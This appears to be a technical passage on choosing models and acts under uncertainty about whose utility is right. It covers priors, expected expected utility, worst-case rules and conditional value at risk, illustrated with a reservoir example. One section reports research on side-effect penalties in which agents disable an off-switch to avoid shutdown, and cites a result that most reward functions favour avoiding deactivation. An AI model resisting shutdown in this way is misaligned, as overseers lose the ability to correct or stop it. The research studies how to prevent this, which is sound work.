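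People who disagree about values can't supply such a sample, because each would label the cases differently. If the authority takes the irrigator's utility as its guess, the fisher's has a correlation of about 0.27 with it under $Q$, and the builder's has a correlation of −1, so no set of utilities positively correlated with the guess includes the builder's. A larger ball around the guess doesn't help, because every positive multiple of the builder's utility lies more than 1 away from the irrigator's on the normalised scale. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the chi-squared penalty is at least as large as any gain possible under the guess, so the authority has no reason to leave the reference distribution and would have to give up on its guess to protect the builder this way.

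## Averaging over a prior on utilities

A worst-case rule takes no account of how likely each utility is to be right. Someone who knows roughly how likely the candidates are could instead put a prior $\beta$ on them and judge a model by its average error:

$$A_\beta(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\beta}\Big[\big|\mathbb{E}_P[u]-\mathbb{E}_Q[u]\big|\Big].$$

The argument for averaging over a prior on utilities assumes that we can express uncertainty about values as probabilities. It also assumes that the utilities share a scale, so that an error of 0.1 is equally bad whichever utility is right. And it assumes that only the expectation matters, so that a 1% chance of an error of 0.2 is as bad as a certain error of 0.002. If all three assumptions are true, the best model is the one with the smallest average error. By the same reasoning, the best act is the one with the highest average expected utility.

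### What the probabilities describe

Suppose that in summer the government will choose between irrigation, building and fishing. The engineer's prior is then an ordinary forecast of that choice. Past decisions provide evidence for it, and in summer everyone finds out which candidate utility was right.

A prior can also describe how utilities vary across a population, which doesn't require believing that one person's values are more correct than another's. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied decisions about prenatal tests that detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often applied one utility function to every patient, and so recommended testing to all women over 35. But the best decision depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with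 Down's syndrome. They treat a new patient's utility as a random draw from a population, whose distribution one can estimate from the databases of utilities that many medical centres keep.

This works because each patient decides for herself, so it doesn't carry over to a decision that affects everyone at once. If 1% of the people around the reservoir fish, a randomly chosen resident has a 1% chance of being a fisher, but that doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the dam should serve fishing.

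A person can also be unsure what is right. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich, 2019) gives the example of parents who know all the relevant facts but still wonder how much to value a child's autonomy. Dietrich assigns each candidate standard a subjective probability of being correct. He leaves open whether such standards are real, constructed or merely subjective, because the uncertainty makes sense on many of these views. Critics reply that nobody's moral doubts are precise enough for exact probabilities.

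The harder case is a dispute in which the irrigator, the builder and the fisher each know what they want, but there may be no fact about whose utility is right. One common way to give a subjective probability meaning is through bets: someone with 20% confidence in a claim would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If nothing could ever settle whether the fisher's utility is the right one, a ticket on that claim would never pay out, so bets can't give its probability meaning. People can still be more or less confident of things they never expect to settle, so this doesn't rule out probabilities for moral views. But for anyone who thinks there is no right utility, the weights in a prior can't express confidence about which one is right.

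The numbers could still be weights, which express how much each person's utility should count. Harsanyi's theorem, as Broome states it, gives a reason to add up people's utilities, but it doesn't treat the weights as chances of being right. The average is calculated the same way in both cases, but the authority has to justify the numbers differently. The engineer can point to evidence for the fisher's 0.01 if it means that the government is unlikely to choose fishing. If it means that the fisher's losses count for about a fiftieth as much as the irrigator's, the authority has to justify that ratio to the fisher.

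### Expected expected utility

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examines the rule that applies this average to acts. Software that makes decisions for a user often has only a distribution over the user's possible utility functions. It can then rank each act $a$ by its *expected expected utility*,

$$\mathrm{EEU}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\beta}\big[\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[u]\big],$$

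where the inner expectation is over outcomes and the outer one is over utilities. Boutilier warns that the resulting decisions are sensitive to how one represents each utility function.

In the reservoir example, suppose the irrigator's utility is right with probability 0.6 and the fisher's with probability 0.4, and the authority can guarantee either a full reservoir or level 2. The table gives the expected expected utility of each act, both when the irrigator's utility runs from 0 to 3 and when we divide it by 3 so that it runs from 0 to 1 like the fisher's.

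| Irrigator's scale | Full reservoir | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 |

The irrigator has the same preferences in both rows, but the authority fills the reservoir in only one of them. Adding a constant to a utility, however, raises every act's average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which act is chosen. The rule therefore doesn't require the utilities to share a zero point, as maximin does.

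Doubling the scale of a utility affects every comparison between acts exactly as doubling its relative weight would. We therefore can't tell from the authority's choices whether it thinks the fisher's utility is likely to be right or that the fisher has a lot at stake. A model's average error is ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on the product of each utility's weight and scale. Defending a prior justifies the weights, but the scales still depend on a normalisation that needs its own defence.

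Boutilier uses the axioms of decision theory to find conditions under which the rule is sensible. We can derive one sufficient condition with the *standard gamble*, in which a person compares a sure outcome with a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Suppose that all the candidate utilities agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and that the difference between the two matters equally whichever candidate is right. We set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and of the worst to 0. If $u$ is the right utility, act $a$ is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[u]$ and the worst otherwise. By the independence axiom, we can substitute this lottery for the act under each candidate. This gives a single lottery whose total chance of the best outcome is $\mathrm{EEU}(a)$, so ranking acts by expected expected utility means ranking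 them by their chance of giving the best outcome.

This condition is hard to meet. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), which clusters people's utility functions, also sets the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, but concedes that the worst outcome needn't have the same value for everyone. At the reservoir, the irrigator's best outcome is the builder's worst. The authority could add two outcomes that everyone ranks best and worst, such as a large payment and the loss of one's home, but it would still have to claim that the gap between them matters equally to all three people.

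Even within a narrow family of utilities, there is a choice of how to scale them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses utilities that are weighted sums of $d$ criteria, and scales the weights in two ways, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Both scales represent the same preferences, but an approximation that is within $\epsilon$ on one is only guaranteed to be within $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ on the other. The scale also affects averages. For example, if one person cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally, their average utility gives the second criterion 25% of the total weight when the weights add up to 1, and 29% when their squares do.

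*An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Preferences* (Wilson and Marinescu, 2020) avoids the common scale because mapping different kinds of consequences to it may require arbitrary choices. Instead, it allows utility values that can't always be compared. Its method returns the set of maximal expected utilities, meaning those that no other available value beats. Several options can remain, and the authority then needs another way to choose among them.

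### Whether only the expectation matters

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple argument for expected utility: a decision rule should weight every possible outcome of an act in proportion to its probability. By the same argument, maximin is a mistake when we are uncertain about values, because it depends only on the worst-case utility function, however improbable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses challenges to expected utility from unbounded values, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Each has a counterpart when we average over a prior on utilities. For instance, unbounded values can let an improbable theory dominate the average, as in the earlier case of total utilitarianism.

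The case for using the expected error also depends on whose errors are averaged. If one person is unsure which utility is right, only one of the errors matters, and the average is that person's expected error. If the utilities belong to different people, each error affects someone. Low errors for some people can then offset a large error for another in the average, without compensating the person who bears it.

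Dietrich points out that "maximise expected value" is ambiguous when people are unsure about both facts and values. Suppose the irrigator's and the builder's standards are equally likely to be right, and both are cautious, in that a gamble's value is halfway between its average value and its worst value. The options are a reservoir that is certain to be full and a coin toss between full and empty. The usual version of the rule calculates an option's value under each standard and then averages the results. The full reservoir is worth 3 by the irrigator's standard and 0 by the builder's, an average of 1.5, while the coin toss is worth 0.75 by both.

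Yet each option has an even chance of being worth 3 and an even chance of being worth 0. *Ex-Ante Expectationalism* combines both kinds of uncertainty before valuing the options, so each gets 0.75. *Ex-Post Expectationalism* averages the values of the final outcomes, so each gets 1.5. The standard version applies risk aversion to the coin but not to ethical uncertainty, and it is hard to see why a cautious person would treat the two differently. The versions agree if every candidate ranks gambles by expected value, as ordinary utility functions do, so the problem arises only for someone who thinks the right standard might be averse to risk.

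### When the prior collapses to one utility

Averaging the value of an act has a surprising consequence. Expected values are linear, so we can take the two averages in either order:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\beta}\big[\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[u]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[\bar u], \qquad \text{where } \bar u(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\beta}[u(x)].$$

An authority that must act without learning more can therefore replace the prior with its mean utility $\bar u$. Chajewska and colleagues describe this as well known, and use it to find the best course of testing by giving each outcome its mean utility. Two priors with the same mean lead to the same choice, even if one reflects near-certainty and the other strong disagreement.

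Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves a version of this result for reinforcement learning. In *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, an agent first explores an environment without any reward. Someone then specifies a reward function $r$, and the agent must act on it immediately. The agent computes a summary $z = \Phi(r)$, usually a short list of numbers, and follows a policy $\pi_z$ it has already prepared for that summary. Many rewards have the same summary and therefore lead to the same policy.

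Ollivier's Proposition 2 identifies the best policy for each summary. It is the optimal policy for $r_z$, the mean of all the rewards with that summary, weighted by the prior. The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and let $d_\pi$ be the discounted distribution of the states that policy $\pi$ visits. Then the average value of the policy over the rewards with summary $z$ is

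$$\mathbb{E}_{r \mid z}\big[V_r^{\pi}\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\mid z}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[r(s)] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[r_z(s)].$$

The last expression is the value of the policy for the single reward $r_z$. If the summary records nothing, we use the same policy for every reward, and it is optimal for the mean reward under the whole prior. Each reward gets its own optimal policy when the summary records everything.

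Uncertainty does not make the policies more cautious, though Ollivier notes that one might have expected it to. Each policy is optimal for some reward, so if the agent can reach the state where $r_z$ is highest, it goes straight there and stays. Under the worst-case rule, the best single policy instead spreads the agent's time over the states as evenly as possible.

### Averages that keep the spread

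The average error of a model doesn't reduce to its error for the mean utility, because it takes the absolute value of each utility's error before averaging. Suppose a ferry operator, whose boat gets stuck in weeds at level 2, has utility $(0,0,-1,0)$, and this utility is as likely to be right as the fisher's. The mean utility is 0 at every level, so every gate setting has the same average value and the authority has no reason to prefer one. But the coarse model is off by 0.2 at level 2 for both people, so its average error is 0.2.

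Averaging the absolute errors can never give less than the error for the mean utility:

$$A_\beta(P,Q) \ge \big|\mathbb{E}_P[\bar u] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\bar u]\big|.$$

If the average error is at most $m$ for every available act, an authority that uses the model to maximise expected expected utility therefore loses at most $2m$ by that standard. A small loss does not imply a small average error, however, because the model can be exact for the mean of two utilities and wrong for both, as it is for the fisher's and the ferry operator's.

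The bound is less helpful if the authority learns the right utility before it acts. Suppose there are ten equally likely utilities and ten gate settings, and for each utility the model underestimates the value of a different setting by 0.2. The average error at any one setting is 0.02. But if the underestimated setting is the best one for each utility, the authority could lose nearly 0.2 whichever utility is right. A bound on the average value loss here has to use the largest error over the settings for each utility, averaged over the utilities.

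Chajewska and colleagues use another average that depends on the spread of utilities. After each answer from a patient, their method finds the best strategy for the current mean utility and estimates its *expected loss*, which is how much better patients could do on average with the best strategy for their own utility. It estimates this by sampling utilities from the prior updated on the answers so far. The questions stop when the expected loss is below a threshold.

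In the reservoir example with both utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the authority chooses level 2. This is the best choice under the fisher's utility, but under the irrigator's, which has probability 0.6, it scores 1/3 lower than the best choice. The expected loss is therefore 0.2, which is also how much the authority would gain on average by learning which utility is right.

If the expected loss is too high, the method selects the question whose answer is expected to improve the decision most. The questions are standard gambles, and a question is worth asking only if an answer could change the strategy. When the utilities of different outcomes are independent under the prior, the expected utility of each strategy is linear in any one outcome's utility. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best question about an outcome is whether its utility is above or below a point where two strategies'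 lines cross and the strategies tie. This leaves a finite number of questions to compare. The method also avoids the usual practice of asking about one outcome repeatedly until the patient reaches indifference, where people's answers are least reliable.

### What an average guarantees to one person

The average error $m$ limits the errors of individual utilities in two ways. Utilities with an error above $km$ can have at most $1/k$ of the prior weight, because any more would push the average above $m$. And a utility with weight $p$ has an error of at most $m/p$, because it contributes $p$ times its error to the average.

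If the irrigator and the builder each have a weight of 0.495 and the fisher has a weight of 0.01, the coarse model's average error is $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$, because the model is exact for the irrigator and the builder. The fisher's error is still 0.2, a hundred times the average. The bound for a utility of weight 0.01 is $0.002/0.01 = 0.2$, which equals the fisher's error.

The usefulness of the first bound depends on what the weights describe. If they are probabilities, an average error of 0.002 means there is at most a 10% chance that the right utility has an error above 0.02. If they are shares of a population, it means at most 10% of the people have an error above 0.02. Those people may well all be fishers, and they may be right to object that the larger errors did not fall on them at random.

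A continuous prior gives each single utility a weight of 0, so the bound for one utility doesn't limit its error. We can still bound the error for $u$ by using nearby utilities. If the utilities that never differ from $u$ by more than $\delta$ have a total weight of $w$, at least one of them has an error of at most $m/w$, so the error for $u$ is at most $m/w + 2\delta$. But $w$ can be tiny. If the prior draws the utility of each of the four water levels independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, only one utility function in 10,000 is within 0.1 of the fisher's at every level. Even an average error of 0.00001 would then guarantee only that the fisher's error is at most 0.3.

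The average gives weaker protection than the maximum, but it is easy to estimate. The engineer can draw utilities from the prior, compute the error for each and take the mean. With errors between 0 and 1, a sample of 2,500 utilities gives a standard error of at most 0.01. Sampling can badly underestimate the maximum, because it can miss a rare utility with a large error. For example, a sample of 100 utilities from the three-person prior has a 37% chance of missing the fisher. The estimated average would then be 0 instead of 0.002, which hardly matters, but the estimated maximum would be 0 instead of 0.2.

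### Priors for rewards that nobody has specified

A designer who has no idea which rewards people will ask for still needs a prior to average over. Ollivier proposes several that assume as little as possible. They depend on $\rho$, the distribution of states in the data the agent has collected.

- The *white noise* prior draws the reward of each state independently, with probability density proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)^2])$.
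- The *Dirichlet* prior favours smooth rewards. It replaces the mean square in that formula with the mean squared difference between the rewards of successive states, plus a small multiple of the mean square.
- The *goal-reaching* prior picks one state $s^*$ at random from the data and gives it a reward of $1/\rho(s^*)$, with nothing anywhere else. A *scattered* version adds up several such rewards with random weights, and approaches white noise as their number grows, if one scales it suitably.

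These priors still build in assumptions about what matters. Under white noise, the reward of a state has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\rho(s)}$, so a state that makes up 1% of the data typically has a reward five times as large as one that makes up 25%. The goal-reaching prior magnifies the rewards of rare states even more. It needs this scaling because the value of reaching a single point in a continuous space would otherwise vanish. But like variance normalisation, these priors assign high stakes to rare outcomes whether or not anyone cares about them.

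People may also adopt such a prior without realising it. *Successor features*, a popular zero-shot method, summarises a reward by fitting it with a weighted sum of chosen state features and then follows the optimal policy for the fitted reward. Ollivier proves that, for given features, this policy is the best on average under a white-noise prior on rewards.

The features themselves can be chosen to do well on average over the prior, but for dense Gaussian priors such as white noise and Dirichlet, the resulting features can be oddly narrow. Suppose the agent can reach any state and stay there, values future rewards almost as much as present ones, and may use only one feature. The best feature is then nonzero at only two states, and the agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. Training produces this feature because the policy visits states where the feature is large, and each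 update then makes the feature larger at the states visited.

A smoother prior doesn't fix this. It gives neighbouring states similar rewards, so checking both would reveal little, and the only change is that the two states move further apart. For the reservoir, the feature might record how someone values a full reservoir compared with an empty one. The fisher values both at 0, so the summary would be 0 and wouldn't show that level 2 matters.

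These features are the best for the average that Ollivier maximises. If they look wrong, the prior doesn't match the rewards that people will specify. Goal-reaching priors lead to smoother features, because a feature that is 0 almost everywhere would miss most goals. Ollivier therefore suggests mixing priors. The average is linear in the prior, so training can simply alternate between them. It is unclear how much this helps. Another option is to subtract a penalty for the variance of performance across rewards. The prior then no longer collapses to its mean, and under white noise the penalty discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states.

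### Keeping random goals attainable

The most direct test of averaging over arbitrary utilities comes from work on side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider an agent whose designers may have given it the wrong reward. They can correct the reward later, but not if the agent has already broken something irreplaceable. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) therefore penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

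$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for its task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If we divide both sums by the number of auxiliary rewards, the fraction is the average change in what the agent could attain, relative to the average that it could attain by doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in four of them and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. A side effect carried a penalty of 2, which the agent never observed. The auxiliary rewards were random, with each state's value drawn from between 0 and 1. The table shows which agents completed the task (or, in Correction, accepted shutdown) without the side effect. Relative reachability penalises only losses.

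| Environment | Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Yes | No | No |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet that is on its way to someone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

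The agents in the AUP column could look ahead with a perfect model of the environment, but a version that compared actions one step at a time failed Correction. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that the agent stays switched on. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the agent can attain a total discounted reward of 250 if it disables the switch now. If it does nothing for one step, it can still attain 249, because it could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a change of 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or is shut down.

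The off-switch also shows why the penalty counts increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals. Avoiding shutdown increases that ability for almost any goal, so a variant of AUP that penalised only decreases failed Correction too.

Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, but five were enough. They argue that if the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, one would need an enormous number of random rewards to get one that resembled "don't have side effects". They conclude that these abilities are correlated, so an agent can preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward even when that reward isn't in the set.

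Averaging the rewards first would have removed the penalty for pushing a crate into a corner. The mean of the random rewards is 0.5 in every state, and the push doesn't change how much of a constant reward the agent can collect. The penalty works because the change is calculated for each reward before averaging.

The evidence is strongest for side effects that hamper many goals, such as getting a crate stuck in a corner or ending the episode. An action that affects only a few of the possible rewards contributes little to the average, as with the fisher's error, and a sample of five rewards could easily include none of those few. A designer worried about a particular loss would have to add a reward that depends on it, which requires knowing about the loss in advance.

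In a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that AUP also works, without reducing task performance, in more complex environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The thesis also proves that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, which helps explain why random rewards are so sensitive to an off-switch.

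Turner then recasts side effects as a game in which a person knows the objective from the start but communicates it to the AI only later. The AI does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. This is an average over a prior, but it rewards flexibility because the AI will know the objective by the time it has to commit. Suppose the irrigator's and the builder's utilities are equally likely to be right, and in spring the authority can either fill the reservoir permanently or hold the water where both uses are still possible. If the authority never learns which utility is right, both plans are worth 1.5 on average. If it learns this in summer, filling the reservoir early is still worth 1.5, but waiting is worth 3. When the two people simply disagree, the authority learns nothing in summer that would settle the choice, so the average gives it no reason to wait.

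## Where the worst case and the average agree, and rules in between

Suppose the water authority has two coarse models and three utilities to protect. Model A has errors of 0, 0 and 0.30 for the three utilities, and model B has an error of 0.12 for each. The worst-case rule selects B, because its largest error is 0.12 and A's is 0.30. Averaging with equal weights selects A, because its average error is 0.10 and B's is 0.12. If the third utility has weight $w$, A's average error is $0.30w$, so both rules select B when $w$ is above 0.4.

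### A prior that leads to the worst-case choice

The agreement above 0.4 is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let $e(M,u)$ be the error of model $M$ for utility $u$, and suppose there are finitely many models and utilities. Let $\lambda$ be a lottery by which the authority chooses its model, and let $\beta$ be a prior on the utilities. Then

$$\min_\lambda \max_\beta \sum_{M,u} \lambda_M \beta_u\, e(M,u) = \max_\beta \min_\lambda \sum_{M,u} \lambda_M \beta_u\, e(M,u).$$

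The left side is the worst-case rule, because the prior that makes the sum largest puts all its weight on the utility with the largest expected error. The right side uses a *least favourable prior*, one under which even the best model does as badly as possible. The theorem implies that the worst-case choice is also a best choice under every least favourable prior. For A and B, both sides equal 0.12, and the least favourable priors are those giving the third utility a weight of at least 0.4. At exactly 0.4 the models tie, so someone averaging with that prior could still pick A and risk an error of 0.30.

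The theorem can fail if the authority can't use lotteries. For example, if we add model C, with errors of 0.30, 0 and 0, and model D, with errors of 0, 0.30 and 0, the worst-case rule still selects B. But B is at least as good as A on average only if the third utility has a weight of at least 0.4. Similarly, B is at least as good as C only if the first utility has that much weight, and at least as good as D only if the second does. These weights would add up to at least 1.2, so no prior makes B the best of the four. A lottery that picks A, C or D with equal probability has an expected error of 0.10 for every utility, which is lower than B's, and this lottery is a best choice under equal weights.

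A lottery is little comfort to the person who ends up with the error of 0.30. The authority can avoid this by averaging the three models' predictions instead of drawing one of the models. Expected values are linear, so

$$\Big| \mathbb{E}_P[u] - \sum_M \lambda_M \mathbb{E}_{Q_M}[u] \Big| \le \sum_M \lambda_M\, e(M,u),$$

and each utility has an error of 0.10 for certain. The authority then has to run three models instead of one.

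Later versions of the theorem cover infinite sets. In one standard version, the set of predictions and the set of priors must both be convex, and at least one of them must be compact. The average error must be convex and lower semicontinuous in the prediction, and concave and upper semicontinuous in the prior. The inequality above shows that the average error is convex in the prediction, and it is concave in the prior because it is linear in the prior. If a search is restricted to models with a few simple equations, the set of predictions may not be convex, because the average of two such models' predictions may not come from any such model.

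### Whether the worst case is a prior in disguise

Someone who favours averaging can use the theorem to argue against the worst-case rule. An authority that picks B over A acts as if the third utility had a weight of at least 0.4, so it should have to defend that number. If the engineer thinks the third utility has only a 5% chance of being right, A's expected error is 0.015 and B's is eight times as large.

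However, the implied prior depends on which models are available. Choosing B over A requires a large weight on the third utility, while choosing B over C requires a large weight on the first. The availability of a different model shouldn't make anyone more confident in a utility. No single prior supports B in all three comparisons, so the worst-case rule can't amount to a belief about which utility is right.

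The shifting weight makes sense if the utilities belong to three people, because the weight goes to whoever the available models serve worst. It is harder to justify if the utilities are hypotheses about a single correct utility.

### A distance that is both a maximum and an average

For maximum mean discrepancy, the worst case and a kind of average are always equal. A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of outcomes are jointly normal. Let $u$ be such a function with mean 0 at every outcome, and let the kernel $k(x,y)$ be the covariance of $u(x)$ and $u(y)$. Write $\delta(x) = P(x) - Q(x)$, so that the signed error for $u$ is $\sum_x \delta(x)u(x)$. Its mean square is

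$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_x \delta(x)u(x)\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{x,y} \delta(x)\delta(y)\,k(x,y).$$

The largest error over the unit ball of the kernel's Hilbert space equals the root-mean-square error of the random utility. Every function $f$ in the space satisfies $f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle$, so its signed error is the inner product of $f$ with $\sum_x \delta(x)k(\cdot,x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest error in the unit ball is the norm of that sum, and the square of this norm is the double sum above. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, prove the equality for any bounded kernel and any two distributions.

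For the reservoir, suppose the utilities of the four levels are independent standard normal variables. The kernel is then 1 for a level paired with itself and 0 for two different levels. The differences between $P$ and $Q$ are 0, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.06, so both quantities are $\sqrt{0.06} \approx 0.245$.

The two guarantees still apply to different utilities. The worst-case bound covers utilities whose squared values add up to at most 1, while the squared values of a random draw add up to 4 on average. Only about 9% of draws meet that limit. The signed error for a random draw has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.245, so its size exceeds 0.245 about 32% of the time. The mean absolute error, the average from the previous section, is about 0.195.

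With infinitely many outcomes, the draws usually fall outside the whole space, not just the ball. A random draw is a sum of independent terms, each adding 1 on average to its squared norm, so the average squared norm of the first $m$ terms is $m$, which grows without limit. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this argument isn't a proof, because the sum converges in too weak a sense. Their proof uses a *zero-one law*, by which a draw belongs to a given space of this kind with probability either 0 or 1. For a process with continuous paths on a compact space, the probability is 0 whenever the process's own kernel space is infinite-dimensional, so enlarging the ball by any finite factor doesn't help.

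Suppose the water can stop anywhere between 0 and 3, and the kernel is $\min(x,y)$. The ball then contains the functions that start at 0 and whose squared slope integrates to at most 1. If the fisher's utility rises in a straight line from 0 at level 1 to 1 at level 2 and falls back to 0 at level 3, its squared slope integrates to 2, so its error is at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.141 for this kernel, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the actual error. But a random draw is a path of Brownian motion, which has no slope anywhere, so no finite multiple of the distance bounds its error for every pair of distributions.

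Someone who uses this distance therefore has to decide which guarantee they want. To use the worst-case guarantee, they need a limit on the norm of the right utility, and to use the average, they need a reason to think that utilities vary like draws from the process. Under suitable conditions the draws lie in a slightly larger Hilbert space, so a different kernel could give the draws worst-case protection, but the distance would then be different too.

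### Averaging over the worst fraction

An authority that finds the average too permissive and the maximum too strict can average over only the worst part of the prior. *Conditional value at risk* is the mean error over the worst fraction $q$ of the prior's weight:

$$\min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\beta}\big[\max(e(u) - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

This formula works even if the cutoff for the worst fraction splits the weight of a single utility. Setting $q = 1$ gives the ordinary average. With finitely many utilities, a small enough $q$ gives the maximum over those with positive weight.

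Suppose the three utilities have equal weights. For any $q$ above one third, A scores $0.10/q$, while B always scores 0.12. B therefore wins when $q$ is below about 0.83.

| Worst fraction of the prior | Largest weight on the third utility | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.33 or less | 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

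The second column shows why the threshold is 0.83. The mean over the worst fraction $q$ equals the highest average error under any prior whose weights are at most $1/q$ times the original ones. B wins when $q$ falls below 0.83 because the third utility can then have a weight above 0.4. Quantilisation, described earlier, limits the density ratio of the authority's actions in the same way.

A simpler rule discards the worst $q$ of the prior and takes the largest remaining error. Financial firms call this *value at risk*. With $q = 0.4$, it ignores the third utility and scores A as perfect.

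### Tests on rewards learned from demonstrations

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies conditional value at risk to an agent that is unsure of its reward function. The agent chooses the policy that maximises $\lambda$ times the expected return over the prior plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the mean return over the worst fraction of reward functions for that policy. With a finite sample of rewards and known dynamics, this is a linear program, whereas maximising value at risk is NP-hard.

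Their first test concerns a factory machine that ages through four states. At each step the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and took the worst 1%. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent never replaces parts. With $\lambda = 0$, it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. Values in between made the tail much better and lowered expected return only a little.

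In Brown and colleagues' second test, an agent watches one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stays on white cells, but the demonstration doesn't cover a corner where the shortest way out crosses red ones. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards consistent with the demonstration. An agent that maximised the mean reward took the shortcut. One that considered only the worst 5%, measured relative to the demonstrator's return, avoided red completely. When they used absolute returns instead, the agent crossed one red cell, because some of the sampled rewards penalised white cells too. Measuring relative to the demonstrator removes the dependence on each reward's zero point, which the absolute version shares with maximin.

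The relative version also beat a maximin method and a risk-neutral method on expected return and tail performance. However, Brown and colleagues judged all the methods by the same sampled rewards that their own method had optimised, which favours it.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test. The researchers extended the method to continuous movement with unknown dynamics and scored the agents on outcomes the experimenters wanted. In one task, a robot had to collect trash and stay out of a grey area. In another, an arm had to reach a target without crossing a region of uncertain value. The agents learned from three and five pairwise comparisons of demonstrations. The table compares the blended rule with an agent that maximises the mean reward under the same kind of learned distribution.

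| Average per episode | Blended rule | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Steps in the grey area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Steps at the arm's target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Steps in the uncertain region | 1.7 | 13.5 |

On the trash task, the mean reward was about the same for being in the white area as for collecting trash, so the agent had little reason to collect any. Many of the sampled rewards penalised the white area, and a policy had to collect trash to do well under those too. Caution also improved ordinary performance because the mean was misleading. The difference at the arm's target is small compared with the spread of 60 to 70 steps. The paper also reports the best value of $\lambda$ for the trash task, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

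Looking only at the tail can also cause practical problems. In a navigation task with a known prior, entering a grey region was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, but the text and results fit this reading.) The policy trained only on the tail ($\lambda = 0$) did worse than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$ on both the average and the tail, apparently because training became unstable.

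### From the arithmetic mean to the minimum

Another family of rules keeps the whole prior but changes how large and small numbers combine. For positive numbers $v_u$ with weights $\beta_u$, the $L^p$ average, or power mean, is

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_u \beta_u v_u^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean is the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, and it approaches the maximum as $p$ increases. When the errors are weighted equally, B has the lower score once $p$ exceeds about 1.2. The root mean square, which has $p = 2$ and appears in the kernel identity, gives A a score of 0.17 and so selects B.

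When larger numbers are better, the power mean favours the worst off only if $p$ is below 1. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. Suppose everyone can tolerate an error of up to 0.40, and we score each model by how far its errors fall below that limit.

| Average of the margins | A (0.40, 0.40, 0.10) | B (0.28, 0.28, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
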